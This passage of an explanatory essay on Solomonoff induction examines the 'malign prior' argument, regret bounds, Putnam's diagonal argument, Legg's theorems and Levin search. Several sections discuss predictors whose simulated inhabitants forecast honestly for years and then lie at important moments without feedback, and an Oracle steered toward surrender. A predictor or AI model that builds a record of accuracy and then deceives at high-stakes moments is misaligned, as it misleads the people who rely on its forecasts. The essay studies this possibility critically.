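Changing the reference machine could reverse a difference of this size, since a translator between two ordinary programming languages takes far more than 66 bits. The dispute matters less for the strong claim than for the question of which programs control the mixture, because Cohen and Christiano are comparing descriptions of tens or hundreds of bits, and either would be tiny beside a million-bit expert. If Cohen is right, a short program that beats the expert may not need simulated reasoners.

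Dai has since suggested a version of the comparison in which both worlds have the same laws. The direct program then consists of those laws, our starting state and a pointer to our planet. The rival consists of the same laws, a different starting state and a pointer to a simulation of our planet that some civilisation has built. The laws add the same number of bits to both programs. If the other parts are also similar in length and the civilisation runs a trillion simulations, the rival programs, one for each simulation, together have about a trillion times the weight of the direct program, an advantage of 40 bits. This advantage comes from the number of rival programs, since each is still about as long as the direct program.

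*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, an essay by a former sceptic, quotes Dai's comparison and also considers worlds with different laws. It concludes that the main question is whether specifying the other world's laws takes more bits than pointing to our planet. Under the universal mixture, the data need not come from a living thing or a robot and could come from a dust cloud. A direct program therefore needs bits to point to a sensor that somebody uses, while a civilisation interested only in decision-makers can leave out most of those bits.

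The essay adds two conditions. Intelligence has to evolve from the other world's laws, because a program that contained a definition of intelligence could use it to find the right planet in our world directly. The civilisation must also arise fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time may be too long. The second condition is a problem only if the civilisation cannot wait for a time with a short description, such as 10^100.

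### Predicting what a person types

A program may have to predict the expert instead of the rain. Xu considers four ways to predict what a person will type next. A program could simulate the person and her immediate surroundings, the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and output what the person types in their simulation.

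Xu thinks that simulating the universe probably takes less code than simulating the Earth or a room, because the universe had a simpler starting state. But a person is easy to find in a simulation built around her, while picking her out from everything else in a simulated universe takes instructions that he expects to be very complicated.

The fourth program could still be the shortest if the other universe is simple enough. Xu compares this to a programming language in which every character of code must appear ten times in a row, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any long program in that language is to put an ordinary program inside quotation marks and add one command that runs it. This adds a fixed number of characters but avoids many more. Simulating another universe can shorten a program in a similar way, but only if that universe's inhabitants can pick out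 the typist using fewer bits than a direct program needs.

The third program also limits how complicated the typist can be. Suppose our universe contains no randomness, and the 25,000-bit direct program reads her keyboard instead of a rain gauge. With more code, it could copy her brain out of the simulation and run it on any data. If that code took 10,000 bits, K(E) would be at most 35,000 bits, and the direct program would no longer be much shorter than the expert.

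For K(E) to be a million bits, most of her complexity must come from chance events that the laws and the starting state do not determine. The 25,000-bit program then spreads its probability over all the people who might have been sitting at that keyboard, and must use the keystrokes to infer which of them is typing. Each of her habits adds to the program's log loss the first time it appears, as the height of a hill did for the rain forecaster.

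If her typing depends only on her brain and what she perceives, an exact copy of her that receives the same sights and sounds would predict every keystroke with no loss, so no shorter program could do better. Her own opinion about what she will type is a much weaker predictor. Suppose she gives a 90% probability to finishing each report by its deadline but meets only half of her deadlines. She loses about 1.74 bits per report on average, while a program of a few bits that always answers 50% loses 1 bit.

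## Whether predictors with aims of their own stay accurate

The inhabitants of a simulated world may have reasons of their own for forecasting well. If they want a town to act in a certain way on a particular day, they can forecast its rain honestly for decades and then give a false forecast on that day. Until then, their program has the same record as one whose forecasts are always honest.

Such a program could satisfy the strong claim and still be a bad guide. Suppose it is much shorter than the meteorologist's million bits and loses 0.05 bits less per day than she does. After 80 years, it leads by about 1,460 bits. It then gives a flood a 0.1% chance when she gives it 50%, and the flood happens. This forecast reduces the program's lead by only about 9 bits, although the town would have done far better to listen to her. She could lie too, but her employers know something about what she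 wants, while the people who use the program may not know that it contains anyone.

### The argument that the mixture is malign

Christiano's argument about simulated civilisations goes beyond the claim that they could reproduce our data. He calls the universal mixture "malign" because he expects such civilisations to control its forecasts at important moments. The argument has three steps:

1. Some simulated civilisations want to influence people who use the mixture, so they reproduce those people's data and their programs keep their weight.
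2. Together, these programs outweigh the ones that follow the users' world directly.
3. At a decision the civilisations care about, enough of them give the same false forecast.

No theorem establishes these steps. The first and third depend on guesses about motives, and the second depends on the bit counts that Christiano and Cohen disputed.

One objection is that a program that makes a million correct forecasts and then a false one must be longer than one that stays accurate, because it needs an instruction to switch. Xu answers in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that the program needs no such instruction. The inhabitants of the world it simulates plan the false forecast, and their plans follow from that world's laws.

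The lie may add nothing to the program's length, but its timing still affects how much weight supports it. If different civilisations spread their lies evenly over a million possible moments, only a millionth of their weight supports a lie at any one moment, a reduction of about 20 bits. Many civilisations may also never lie. Cohen estimates 5 bits for this step, or one in 32. On that estimate, even if simulated reasoners held all of the mixture's weight and every liar told the same lie at once, the mixture would give the false outcome a probability of only about 3%.

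Civilisations with different aims might also cancel out one another's influence. Xu replies that weight falls so fast with program length that one simple world could have most of the influence. Alternatively, a hundred equally influential civilisations could each act with a 1% chance, so that about one acts at a time. Simulating other worlds also takes computing power that a civilisation could use for things it values, but Xu thinks the simulation might be worthwhile because the computing power needed is roughly fixed, while the number of worlds to influence is large. On the other hand, if people everywhere distrusted the mixture and stopped using it, nobody would have a reason to manipulate it.

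### What the regret bound limits

The regret bound holds whatever the programs in the mixture contain, including inhabitants who lie. Suppose our world has no randomness and the 25,000-bit direct program, which simulates our world's laws and reads the meteorologist's sensor, predicts the data perfectly. The mixture's total loss then never exceeds about 25,000 bits. The table shows how many bad forecasts of a given kind that allows, if the mixture has no loss on the others.

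| Probability given to what actually happens | Loss per forecast | Most such forecasts possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 25,000 |
| 10% | 3.32 bits | 7,525 |
| 1% | 6.64 bits | 3,762 |
| One in a million | 19.93 bits | 1,254 |

The limit exists because the mixture loses 99% of its remaining weight each time it assigns 99% probability to something that doesn't happen. After 3,762 such errors, the direct program would hold more than 1% of the remaining weight, so the mixture could no longer give the truth a probability as low as 1%.

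A generator loses all its weight with its first wrong bit, so its inhabitants can lie only once, while the inhabitants of a program that returns probabilities can lie repeatedly. If such a program had a lead of 100 bits over an honest program that predicts perfectly, it could give the actual outcome a probability of 1% on fifteen occasions and still have slightly more weight.

The regret bound does not limit when these losses come, and accurate forecasts do not reduce the loss it still permits. If the mixture has lost only 700 bits after fifty years, the theorem still permits it to lose another 24,300. The guarantee that the mixture's forecasts approach the truth, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates, also gives no date after which a user can trust every forecast.

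Log loss also ignores the stakes of a forecast. Hutter's bound on decision losses partly accounts for them, but it requires each loss to lie between 0 and 1. If a flood does a million times as much harm as a wasted umbrella, the flood has to count as 1 and the umbrella as a millionth. For a 25,000-bit source, the bound then allows total losses equal to about 34,700 floods, even if someone who knew the source would lose nothing.

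Some false forecasts add no log loss because nobody observes the outcome they describe. For example, a town council might ask how likely a flood is if it keeps the floodgates closed, and then open them because of the answer. Nobody will observe what would have happened with the gates closed. Christiano has argued that inhabitants could save their lies for important decisions without feedback. He would not consider the problem important if people received feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from mistakes.

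Readers of *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* disagreed in the comments about how much the bounds protect against predictors with their own goals. One relied on the limit on total error. Another replied that such predictors could stay well within that limit and time their errors carefully. This commenter offered perhaps $400 for a written explanation of why the bounds rule them out.

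### Asking the expert when the models disagree

A program that can ask for help can have a guarantee about individual events. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a program that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. At each step, it lists the models of the demonstrator with the most weight. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any listed model gives it, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.

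Suppose the program imitates a meteorologist who issues flood warnings. One listed model assigns a 95% probability to her issuing a warning today, and a lying model assigns 1%. The program issues a warning with probability 1%, stays silent with probability 5%, and asks her with probability 94%. The lying model can make the program ask more often, but it cannot make silence likely.

Cohen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability of an event when the program acts, if that event would be unlikely with the demonstrator always in charge. They also prove that the requests for help become rare. In a toy example with about half a million possible models, the program imitated a travel agent whose clients would leave if the recommendations seemed wrong. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left.

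The guarantee holds only if an accurate model of the demonstrator stays on the list. A model stays on the list if its weight is at least a chosen fraction of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. If a deceptive model starts 24,300 bits ahead of the accurate one, that fraction has to be below 2^(−24,300) to keep the accurate model, which could let an enormous number of other models onto the list. The method also aims to match the expert, so it offers no way to trust a short program over her.

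### Real and simulated planets

Dai's comparison of a real planet with simulations of it gives the most concrete case for the second step of the malign argument. Both worlds follow the same laws and contain no chance events, so the two kinds of program differ only in their starting states and pointers to the planet or to a simulation of it. The simulating civilisation and its machines need no separate description, because they arise when the program runs the laws. Each simulation is a full physical copy of the planet with hidden devices that can interfere with crucial events. If a trillion simulations each have about as much weight as the real planet, its people should expect constant departures from ordinary physics. Dai adds that some civilisations would never run such simulations, but expects the others to run enough to make up for this.

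Dai's factor of a trillion holds only if the pointers to the simulations are no longer than the pointer to the real planet. Picking one simulation out of a trillion ordinarily takes about 40 more bits, which would cancel the advantage of having so many. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* therefore denies that running a trillion simulations gives a civilisation a trillion times the weight it would have from running one.

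In the essay itself, Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, points out that a description must also specify when the simulators interfere. At most about two million moments can have descriptions of 20 bits or less, so easily described moments become scarce as time passes. The planet's people would therefore eventually learn that they are not in a simulation of this kind. Wyeth concedes that descriptions lengthen very slowly for later moments, so the possibility could affect forecasts for many years, especially around important events.

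Dai's partial answer is that after interfering in one simulation, the simulators can stop it and start another from an untouched copy, so they never run out of simulations that match the data. However, every new simulation needs its own pointer, and all the pointers share a fixed total weight. If a 25,000-bit direct program predicts perfectly, there can be at most about 164,000 occasions on which the mixture gives a probability of 10% or more to a departure that doesn't happen. Those occasions could still include every crucial decision in a civilisation's history.

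### Wyeth's partial change of mind

Wyeth used to reject the malign argument because he saw the mixture as a model of good reasoning. On that view, if good reasoning assigns a high probability to being in a simulation, people should take the possibility seriously too, and the mixture's estimate is not a mistake that anyone can exploit.

He changed his mind partly because the mixture does not assume that something inside the world it predicts is computing the mixture. People know that whatever predicts their universe is part of it. Without that assumption, a direct program needs extra bits to point to a sensor that somebody uses, so the mixture may give simulations of decision-makers more weight than people have reason to. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, try to state and prove related failures for the idealised agent AIXI.

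Wyeth still lists many obstacles. The other world has to be simple, evolve intelligence fairly early and have enough computing power to run the simulations. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing worlds they can never reach, which he suspects may be a philosophical mistake. They may also need to coordinate with other civilisations attempting the same thing, which could be difficult because none of them can compute the mixture in which they are competing.

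Our world has to be computable and preferably simple, or the civilisation will need far more simulations to include it. Someone in our world must also be able to reason about the other world, which is hard if that world has much more computing power than ours. Even if all these conditions hold, Wyeth does not expect the simulation to start with a drastic advantage, and he expects it to lose weight in the mixture over time. He guesses that the mixture is probably not malign in practice.

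### Influencing something that nobody can compute

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objects that the inhabitants of a computable world can only simulate people who use a computable approximation of the universal mixture, because the inhabitants cannot compute the mixture itself. People who need answers within their lifetimes would prefer an approximation that favours fast programs. A program that simulates galaxies before it outputs anything useful is extremely slow, so it would have very little weight in that approximation. The inhabitants could then influence the exact mixture, but not the approximations that people use.

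The inhabitants would also simulate themselves, because a close approximation to the mixture would run their own program along with many others. Their simulation would contain a slower copy of their world, which would contain a still slower copy. By the time the simulation reached the moment when someone read their output, that moment would be far in their own past.

The main reply is that influencing a procedure can take much less knowledge than carrying it out. If ten experts advise a government, one of them can guess which signs of competence the officials will trust, without building a copy of the government. A chess program can play well even if it treats its opponent's later moves as random. The inhabitants might work out roughly who uses the mixture and for what, without simulating every detail.

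nostalgebraist answers that a small inaccuracy can change a system's behaviour completely. The thin layer of slow air next to an aircraft's wing, for instance, takes up hardly any space, but ignoring it gives badly wrong predictions about the flight. Each approximate mixture would contain an even rougher one, and nobody in the exchange could show that the errors stayed small all the way down.

The inhabitants might not need to know the mixture's answer in advance. They could simulate another world until someone there consults the mixture, and then write a separate stream for each possible answer. Each bit of the answer would halve the weight behind the right stream. A direct program of our world can't compute the answer either, so it would lose weight at the same rate. This method would work even if the other world contained a device that computed the exact mixture, but it would not help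 the inhabitants manipulate people who used only fast programs.

### A malign predictor without the mixture

Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, tries to avoid the dispute about computability. He imagines a superintelligent machine, the Oracle, that always honestly predicts what people will observe. Humanity is deciding whether to go to war with an alien civilisation or give in to its demands for territory, and asks the Oracle how likely the President is to approve of each choice ten years later.

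Ordinary evidence suggests that war would earn more approval than surrender. But the Oracle reasons that important moments like this one take little computation to simulate, so for each real one there may be millions of simulations. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation, run by someone who wants to influence real Oracles. It also thinks the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. Such simulators would show a satisfied President after a surrender and a dissatisfied one after a war. The Oracle therefore predicts that surrender will earn more approval, and humanity gives up its territory.

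This argument relies on the number of simulations, where Christiano's relies on short programs. The Oracle also needs only reasonable guesses about which civilisations exist, so it doesn't have to compute the universal mixture. In a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy similarly argues that the danger doesn't depend on the details of Solomonoff induction. She thinks it arises for any sufficiently powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses are about its own observations. A million-bit predictor could meet those conditions as easily as a 400-bit one, so choosing the longer program would not by itself avoid the problem.

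Matolcsi mainly blames the question put to the Oracle, because an answer that gives only the probability of approval leaves out the stakes. A real decision about territory affects far more than the same decision in a small simulation, so people should weight each possibility by how much depends on it. Suppose the Oracle assigns a 99% probability to being in a simulation, but a million times as much depends on the choice if the world is real. The real case then carries about 10,000 times as much weight in the decision, and war remains the better choice.

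Several commenters doubted that anyone could work out what the simulators want. If the simulators are as likely to favour one side as the other, their existence gives no reason to change a forecast. Matolcsi replied that even a slight tendency in their values would be enough. He also thinks all possible simulators would favour handing power to an AI that works out what simulators in general want and then serves those aims. He admits the argument probably has little practical importance in the near future.

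## What no short or computable predictor can do

For every computable predictor, there is a computable sequence on which it does no better than a coin toss. This is true even of a program that consults an honest simulated civilisation with unlimited time. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the argument in 1963, and later researchers used the same method to find limits on the universal mixture and on short programs.

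### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap, who sought a formula for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam treated such a formula as the design of a learning machine and asked whether there could be a best one. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), sets out two conditions for such a machine, which in simplified form are:

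1. If the data follow any computable pattern, the machine's probability for the correct next bit eventually rises above one half and stays there.
2. A program can compute the machine's probabilities, given enough time and memory.

No machine meets both conditions. For any computable predictor, a short program can produce a sequence that defeats it by repeating three steps:

1. Run the predictor on the bits so far to get its probability that the next bit is 1.
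2. If that probability is above one half, output 0. Otherwise, output 1.
3. Add the new bit to the data.

Every step of the construction finishes, so the sequence is computable. The predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half, so it fails the first condition and loses at least one bit per observation. Another program could run the same predictor, use its forecasts to work out each next bit, and give that bit probability one. That program would lose nothing, so the predictor's regret against it grows without limit.

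The resulting sequence can be very simple. Laplace's rule of succession starts by giving each bit a probability of 1/2, so the program outputs 1. The rule then gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, so the program outputs 0. The counts are now equal, and the cycle repeats. The sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which the 8-bit alternator from the earlier example predicts perfectly. Over the first ten bits, Laplace's rule loses about 11.4 bits, more than the coin-flip predictor's 10.

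Putnam's own example was a law that every prime-numbered position is red. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. Carnap would admit only laws in which each outcome depends on a fixed number of outcomes just before it. Putnam thought that existing scientific methods could establish the prime-number law, so an adequate formula should be able to as well. Laplace's rule would still fail under Carnap's restriction, because the restriction allows the alternating sequence, in which each bit depends only on the one before it.

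Putnam believed that scientists escape the argument because they propose theories. They can use the first proposed hypothesis that fits all the data so far, and they will settle on the true one if anybody ever proposes it. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, answers that this method depends on an outside supply of hypotheses. No program can supply every computable hypothesis without including some that never give an answer. If scientists may use such a supply, a Bayesian mixture may use it too, and will also learn the true hypothesis. So if a program could reproduce a human expert's forecasts, including the hypotheses she thinks up along the way, her forecasts will fail on some computable sequence.

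### Why no program can compute the mixture's forecasts

The universal mixture meets Putnam's first condition, since its forecasts approach certainty on every computable sequence. They must therefore fail the second.

The difficulty comes from programs that never give an answer. Mixing only the predictors that always answer would require a complete list of them, which no program can print. The same problem arises for functions on whole numbers. Suppose a program could list every computable function that always returns a number, as f₁, f₂, f₃, .... Then the function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and always return a number, so it would be on the list, perhaps as f₇. But g(7) is f₇(7) + 1, so g can't be f₇, and the same argument rules out every other place on the list.

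Levin avoided this contradiction by allowing programs that get stuck. A complete list is then easy to make because it includes every program. If f₇(7) never returns a number, neither does g(7), so f₇ and g can be the same function. Semimeasures apply this idea to probabilities, since the probability missing from a semimeasure belongs to programs that have stopped producing output. M is such a semimeasure, so it belongs to the class it dominates.

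A program can approximate M(x) from below. It runs all inputs in parallel and adds 2^(−|p|) for each input p it finds that counts towards M(x). The total never falls and converges to M(x), but nobody can tell how much is still missing.

This doesn't work for forecasts, because the forecast of a 1 is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and the estimates of both keep rising as the search continues. Suppose the search has reached 0.02 for M(x1) and 0.04 for M(x), which gives a forecast of 50%. It then finds an input that produces x followed by a 1, which adds 0.01 to both totals and raises the forecast to 60%. The next inputs it finds produce x followed by a 0, which adds 0.05 to M(x) alone and lowers the forecast to 30%.

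Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015 that no other procedure can approximate the forecasts from below either. Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. If there were such a procedure, a program could detect every case in which the mixture gives a 1 a probability above one half, simply by waiting for the approximation to pass that level. It could then build a sequence as follows:

1. Search for a number of ones after which the mixture gives another 1 a probability above one half. The search must succeed, because an endless row of ones is computable and the mixture learns it.
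2. Output that many ones, followed by a 0.
3. Search for a further run of ones that brings the forecast above one half again, output the run and another 0, and repeat this step forever.

The sequence is computable, so the mixture's forecasts should approach certainty on it. But the mixture gives each of the infinitely many zeros a probability below one half, so the supposed procedure cannot exist.

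The forecasts do have a weaker property called limit computability. A program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right forecast, but any guess may be worse than the one before, and there is no general way to tell when the series has settled. Solomonoff's rescaling, which makes the probabilities sum to one, doesn't make the forecasts easier to compute, and even the rescaled version of M itself is only limit computable.

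Sterkenburg shows that Putnam's argument also applies if we accept limit-computable predictors as legitimate and look for the best among them. A program with a halting oracle can compute any limit-computable predictor's forecasts and build a sequence that does the opposite. The same holds at every higher level of incomputability.

Putnam also wanted probabilities for whole scientific theories, which need a richer language than strings of bits. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) studies probabilities for statements in a language that includes arithmetic. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir's 1982 framework gives every truth of arithmetic a probability of one. No formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, and no program can compute them. A formula that defined them would also define the set of arithmetical truths, which the logician Alfred Tarski proved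 impossible.

Gaifman and Snir's solution was to require a definition only for simple statements such as "day 7 was wet and day 8 was dry", whose probabilities determine those of all other statements. Mercier and colleagues object that this leaves out the statements that arithmetic was included to express, such as "every prime-numbered day is wet". They try a weaker framework based on what is provable instead of what is true. It allows probabilities that a formula can define, but still none that a program can compute.

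### How complex a powerful predictor must be

Putnam's argument shows that every computable predictor fails on some sequence. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), relates the complexity of that sequence to the complexity of the predictor. His predictors name the next bit without giving a probability, and a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. Legg's main theorem is that any predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. The proof is short:

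1. For any predictor p, consider the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of p's guess. A program for it needs only p and a little extra code, so its complexity is at most K(p) + c, where c is a constant.
2. p gets every bit of this sequence wrong, so it doesn't learn it.
3. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have a complexity above n. Therefore K(p) + c is greater than n.

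A predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough to eventually predict any infinite sequence produced by a program of at most n bits. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that keep producing output forever. The predictor stores h and runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel. After k observations, it waits until h of them have each produced k + 1 bits, then predicts the next bit using one whose output matches the data. Once k is large enough, only the h programs that run forever can produce that much output, so the predictor doesn't wait for the others. For n = 1,000, storing h takes about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the code has a fixed length.

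Under the theorem, a short predictor can still learn some complex sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros. A long predictor can also be weak, since a million-bit program may contain little more than a list of hill heights.

Legg's stronger result, that some computable sequences cause every predictor shorter than n bits to keep making mistakes forever, uses a combined predictor. This predictor counts the mistakes each short predictor has made and copies the guess of the one with the fewest. The proof then constructs a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the combined predictor's guess, so at each step one of the predictors with the fewest mistakes makes another. Because there are finitely many short predictors, all of their mistake counts must grow forever.

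Legg also proves that the most powerful predictors cannot be identified by mathematical proof. If a formal system's theorems are all true, then for every n above some level, it contains no proof that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, even though such predictors exist. If it did, a program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the predictor it concerns. Apart from a fixed amount of code, this program would need only enough bits to specify n, which is about 20 if n is a million. The printed predictor would then have a complexity far below a million, contradicting the main theorem.

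For reasonable formal systems and reference machines, Legg puts the threshold at around n = 1,000. Above it, a program with the right value of h would be one of these powerful predictors, but nobody could prove which value is right. Legg concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Nobody could prove that a program which consults a simulated civilisation has this degree of general skill, but its record could still be a good reason to trust it on a particular subject.

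### Beating one expert and beating all of them

Together, these theorems rule out a single short program that beats every expert on every sequence. Suppose q is the 4,000-bit program from the earlier table that queries a simulated civilisation. A program that runs q and always outputs the bit to which q gives the lower probability, or either bit if they are tied, might take 4,050 bits. On the resulting sequence, q loses at least one bit per observation, while an expert who knows how the sequence was made loses nothing. Giving the civilisation more time doesn't help, because the opposing program runs the same simulation for just as long.

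The strong claim is about a particular expert and her subject, here a meteorologist and rain. Rain doesn't depend on q's forecasts, so q could lose to the meteorologist on the sequence built to defeat q and still beat her at predicting rain. The theorems also imply that some computable sequence defeats her at every step. Its complexity could be as high as about a million bits, or as low as that of the alternating sequence that defeats Laplace's rule. As a longer predictor than q, she could learn more sequences than q can, but her length doesn't guarantee that she does.

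Weather is also unlikely to resemble the sequences that no short predictor can learn, because those sequences take an extraordinary amount of time to compute. Legg describes a single short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit some program can produce in fewer than 2^n steps, for all sufficiently large n. Suppose the weather contains no chance events and a program can simulate it using 10^100 steps per day. That program meets the time limit from day 341, so Legg's predictor will eventually learn the daily rainfall record.

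This is much weaker than beating the meteorologist. After n observations, Legg's predictor uses only programs of at most n bits, so it could not use the 25,000-bit direct program until it had 68 years of rain observations. It might then follow a huge number of shorter programs that fit for a while before failing. Legg's definition of learning allows any finite number of mistakes, whereas the strong claim requires a lower total loss over a stated period.

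Yudkowsky makes a similar point about his 400-bit civilisation in *Complexity and Intelligence*. Given the description of another 400-bit machine, the civilisation might be unable to work out how that machine behaves, because the machine might contain a vast civilisation of its own or something even harder to understand. His examples are mathematical questions, such as whether a machine ever halts, but the limit has the same form as Legg's. A program that answers the halting question correctly for all machines up to some size cannot be much smaller than that size.

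He stresses that this is only an upper limit on ability, and that real programs would fall far short of it. He would "drop dead of shock" if a machine with 500 states solved the halting problem for all machines with up to 50. He also wonders what the largest n is for which our descendants, given infinite space and time, could agree on the Busy Beaver number BB(n). He guesses 15, or perhaps 20, but surely not 100. To work out BB(100), they would have to settle whether each 100-state machine halts, and fewer than 100 states could be enough to simulate a civilisation as capable as theirs. One of the machines might therefore simulate such a civilisation, wait for it to decide whether that same machine halts, and then do the opposite.

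### People who defy a forecast

A person who can see a program's prediction can defeat it in the same way as Putnam's sequence. Suppose a screen shows a program's probability that Anna will leave a room by the left door rather than the right. She reads the screen and takes the door with the lower probability, or the left door if they are equal. The program loses at least one bit each time, because the door she takes never has a probability above 50%. This is true even if the program simulates Anna perfectly and can work out which door she would take after each possible display. Its best option is always to show 50%, which loses exactly one bit.

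Anna is nevertheless easy to predict for an observer who can read the screen and whose own forecast she doesn't see. The observer can reverse the forecast on the screen and always be right, using a program of only a few bits. If the screen showed the forecasts of a million-bit expert, this tiny program would beat the expert every time without knowing anything else about Anna. A comparison between a short program and an expert is therefore fair only if both forecast under the same conditions. If Anna sees only one of the forecasts, or if both predictors can read the screen but only one has to write on it, their scores may be a poor measure of their skill.

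A forecast can influence the person it describes and still be correct. Suppose that after seeing a probability p, Anna leaves by the left door with probability 0.9 − 0.5p. A forecast of 60% is then correct, because 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. The original case has no correct forecast because her behaviour switches abruptly at 50%. If she instead tossed a fair coin whenever the screen showed 50%, a forecast of 50% would be correct.

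Randomness of this kind also helps when two agents try to predict each other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that predict their own actions as well as everything else, using hypotheses that include worlds containing agents like themselves. To make their forecasts of one another consistent, the framework uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult it. The oracle can answer at random when a probability is exactly on the borderline. No program can compute its answers, so the framework is an ideal rather than a method real predictors could use to forecast Anna.

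No machine could show Anna the universal mixture's forecasts, since they are incomputable. But she could defy any computable approximation to them.

### Neth's dilemma

A common objection to Solomonoff induction is that the choice of reference machine is arbitrary. The standard reply is that the mixtures for different machines almost surely come to agree as data accumulate. Another common objection is that nobody can compute the mixture, and the standard reply is that people can use computable approximations. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that the two replies cannot both succeed, because computable approximations need not come to agree.

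Each universal mixture dominates all the others, so a theorem guarantees that their forecasts converge, except on a set of sequences to which they give a total probability of zero. Computable approximations have no such guarantee. For each approximation, Putnam's argument provides a computable sequence on which the approximation never gives the next bit a probability above one half, so it gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. A different approximation may give the same sequence a positive probability.

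Two simple predictors show the result. Predictor A always forecasts 50%. Predictor B starts with half its weight on A and half on a program that predicts only zeros. If the data begin with ten zeros, B gives the next zero a probability of about 99.95%, while A still gives it 50%. If the zeros continue forever, B's probability that they will never end approaches 100%, while A's stays at zero. The two predictors therefore approach the greatest possible disagreement on the same evidence, and B initially gives this endless run of zeros a 50% chance.

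Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to the mixture, given some reference machine and suitable finite limits. Even A and B count, though they are hardly serious attempts at Solomonoff induction. We therefore learn little about how a predictor will forecast from calling it an approximation.

In Neth's view, those who rely on approximations must defend their choice of reference machine directly. They must also defend their method of approximation, since two methods applied to the same machine can disagree forever. Those who rely on convergence must accept that the ideal method is essentially incomputable, and Neth sees no clear reason for them to use a computable approximation that lacks convergence.

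One response is to accept only approximations that give zero probability to the same events, since these would converge almost surely. Neth answers that all of them would then have to rule out some computable sequences before any data arrive, which is the kind of assumption Solomonoff induction was supposed to avoid. This may be tolerable if nobody expects to encounter the excluded sequences, but deciding which sequences are that unlikely requires assumptions about the world that go beyond computability.

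A referee suggested a different response. A person could adopt the universal mixture as their beliefs and use approximations only to calculate what those beliefs are. Two approximations that disagreed would then be like two inaccurate calculators. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if anyone could hold such beliefs, but he finds it plausible that a physical agent can represent and act on only computable probabilities.

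Neth's argument is aimed at the hope for a universal starting point that assumes nothing beyond computability. It doesn't trouble people who already think that starting probabilities express personal assumptions, because they never expected evidence to remove every disagreement between reasonable people. Solomonoff called his method a "gold standard" for systems of induction. Sterkenburg doubts that this standard offers much practical guidance, because the advice to approximate it amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks researchers would do better to examine the assumptions that any computable method must make.

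Part of the weak claim still holds for computable approximations of the universal mixture. The regret bound covers every predictor that the approximation includes, but not those it leaves out, and these may include the short programs that would make the strong claim useful. A 4,000-bit program that simulates a civilisation for a trillion years before each forecast may well beat the meteorologist, but any approximation that people could run in practice would leave it out.

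## The effect of limited time and memory

The universal mixture weights programs by length alone. A program that simulates a world for billions of years before each forecast gets the same weight as an equally long program that answers at once. Extra running time takes hardly any extra code, since an instruction to continue for 10^100 steps is only slightly longer than one to continue for ten. The idea that short programs contain brilliant forecasters depends on allowing long running times, because simulating evolution takes a great many steps.

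### A ranking that reverses

Suppose the 4,000-bit program that consults a simulated civilisation needs 10^100 steps per forecast, while the meteorologist's million-bit program needs 10^15. Both step counts are invented. On a computer that performs 10^15 steps per second, her program takes one second and the 4,000-bit program takes about 3 × 10^77 years. A town that can wait three hours for tomorrow's forecast has time for about 10^19 steps.

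| | Civilisation program | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| Steps per forecast | 10^100 | 10^15 |
| Base-2 logarithm of the steps | 332 | 50 |
| Length plus logarithm | 4,332 | 1,000,050 |
| Finishes within 10^19 steps | No | Yes |

Ranking by length strongly favours the civilisation program over the expert. The three-hour limit excludes the civilisation program and keeps the expert, regardless of which forecasts better. Several methods use a milder penalty, adding the logarithm of the running time to the length, but this hardly changes the ranking by length.

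A time limit can also change the expert's own complexity. In a universe without randomness, a program of about 35,000 bits could simulate the universe and copy the meteorologist's brain out of it. If programs are limited to 10^19 steps, the shortest one that reproduces her forecasts might be a million bits long. Many of those bits would store the results of a long computation.

Limits on memory are looser than limits on time. A program can fill at most one new memory cell per step, so a time limit also caps its memory. But a program can reuse memory, and 1,000 bits can pass through about 10^301 states before any state repeats. A memory limit could therefore prevent a program from simulating a galaxy but still let it simulate a small world almost indefinitely.

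### Levin's search

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a program search that takes running time into account. In phase i, the search runs every program of up to i bits, giving a program of k bits 2^(i−k) steps. In phase 30, for example, a 10-bit program gets about a million steps and a 20-bit program about a thousand. A program therefore finishes by phase i if its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time is at most i. The smallest such sum among the programs that produce a given output is that output's Kt complexity.

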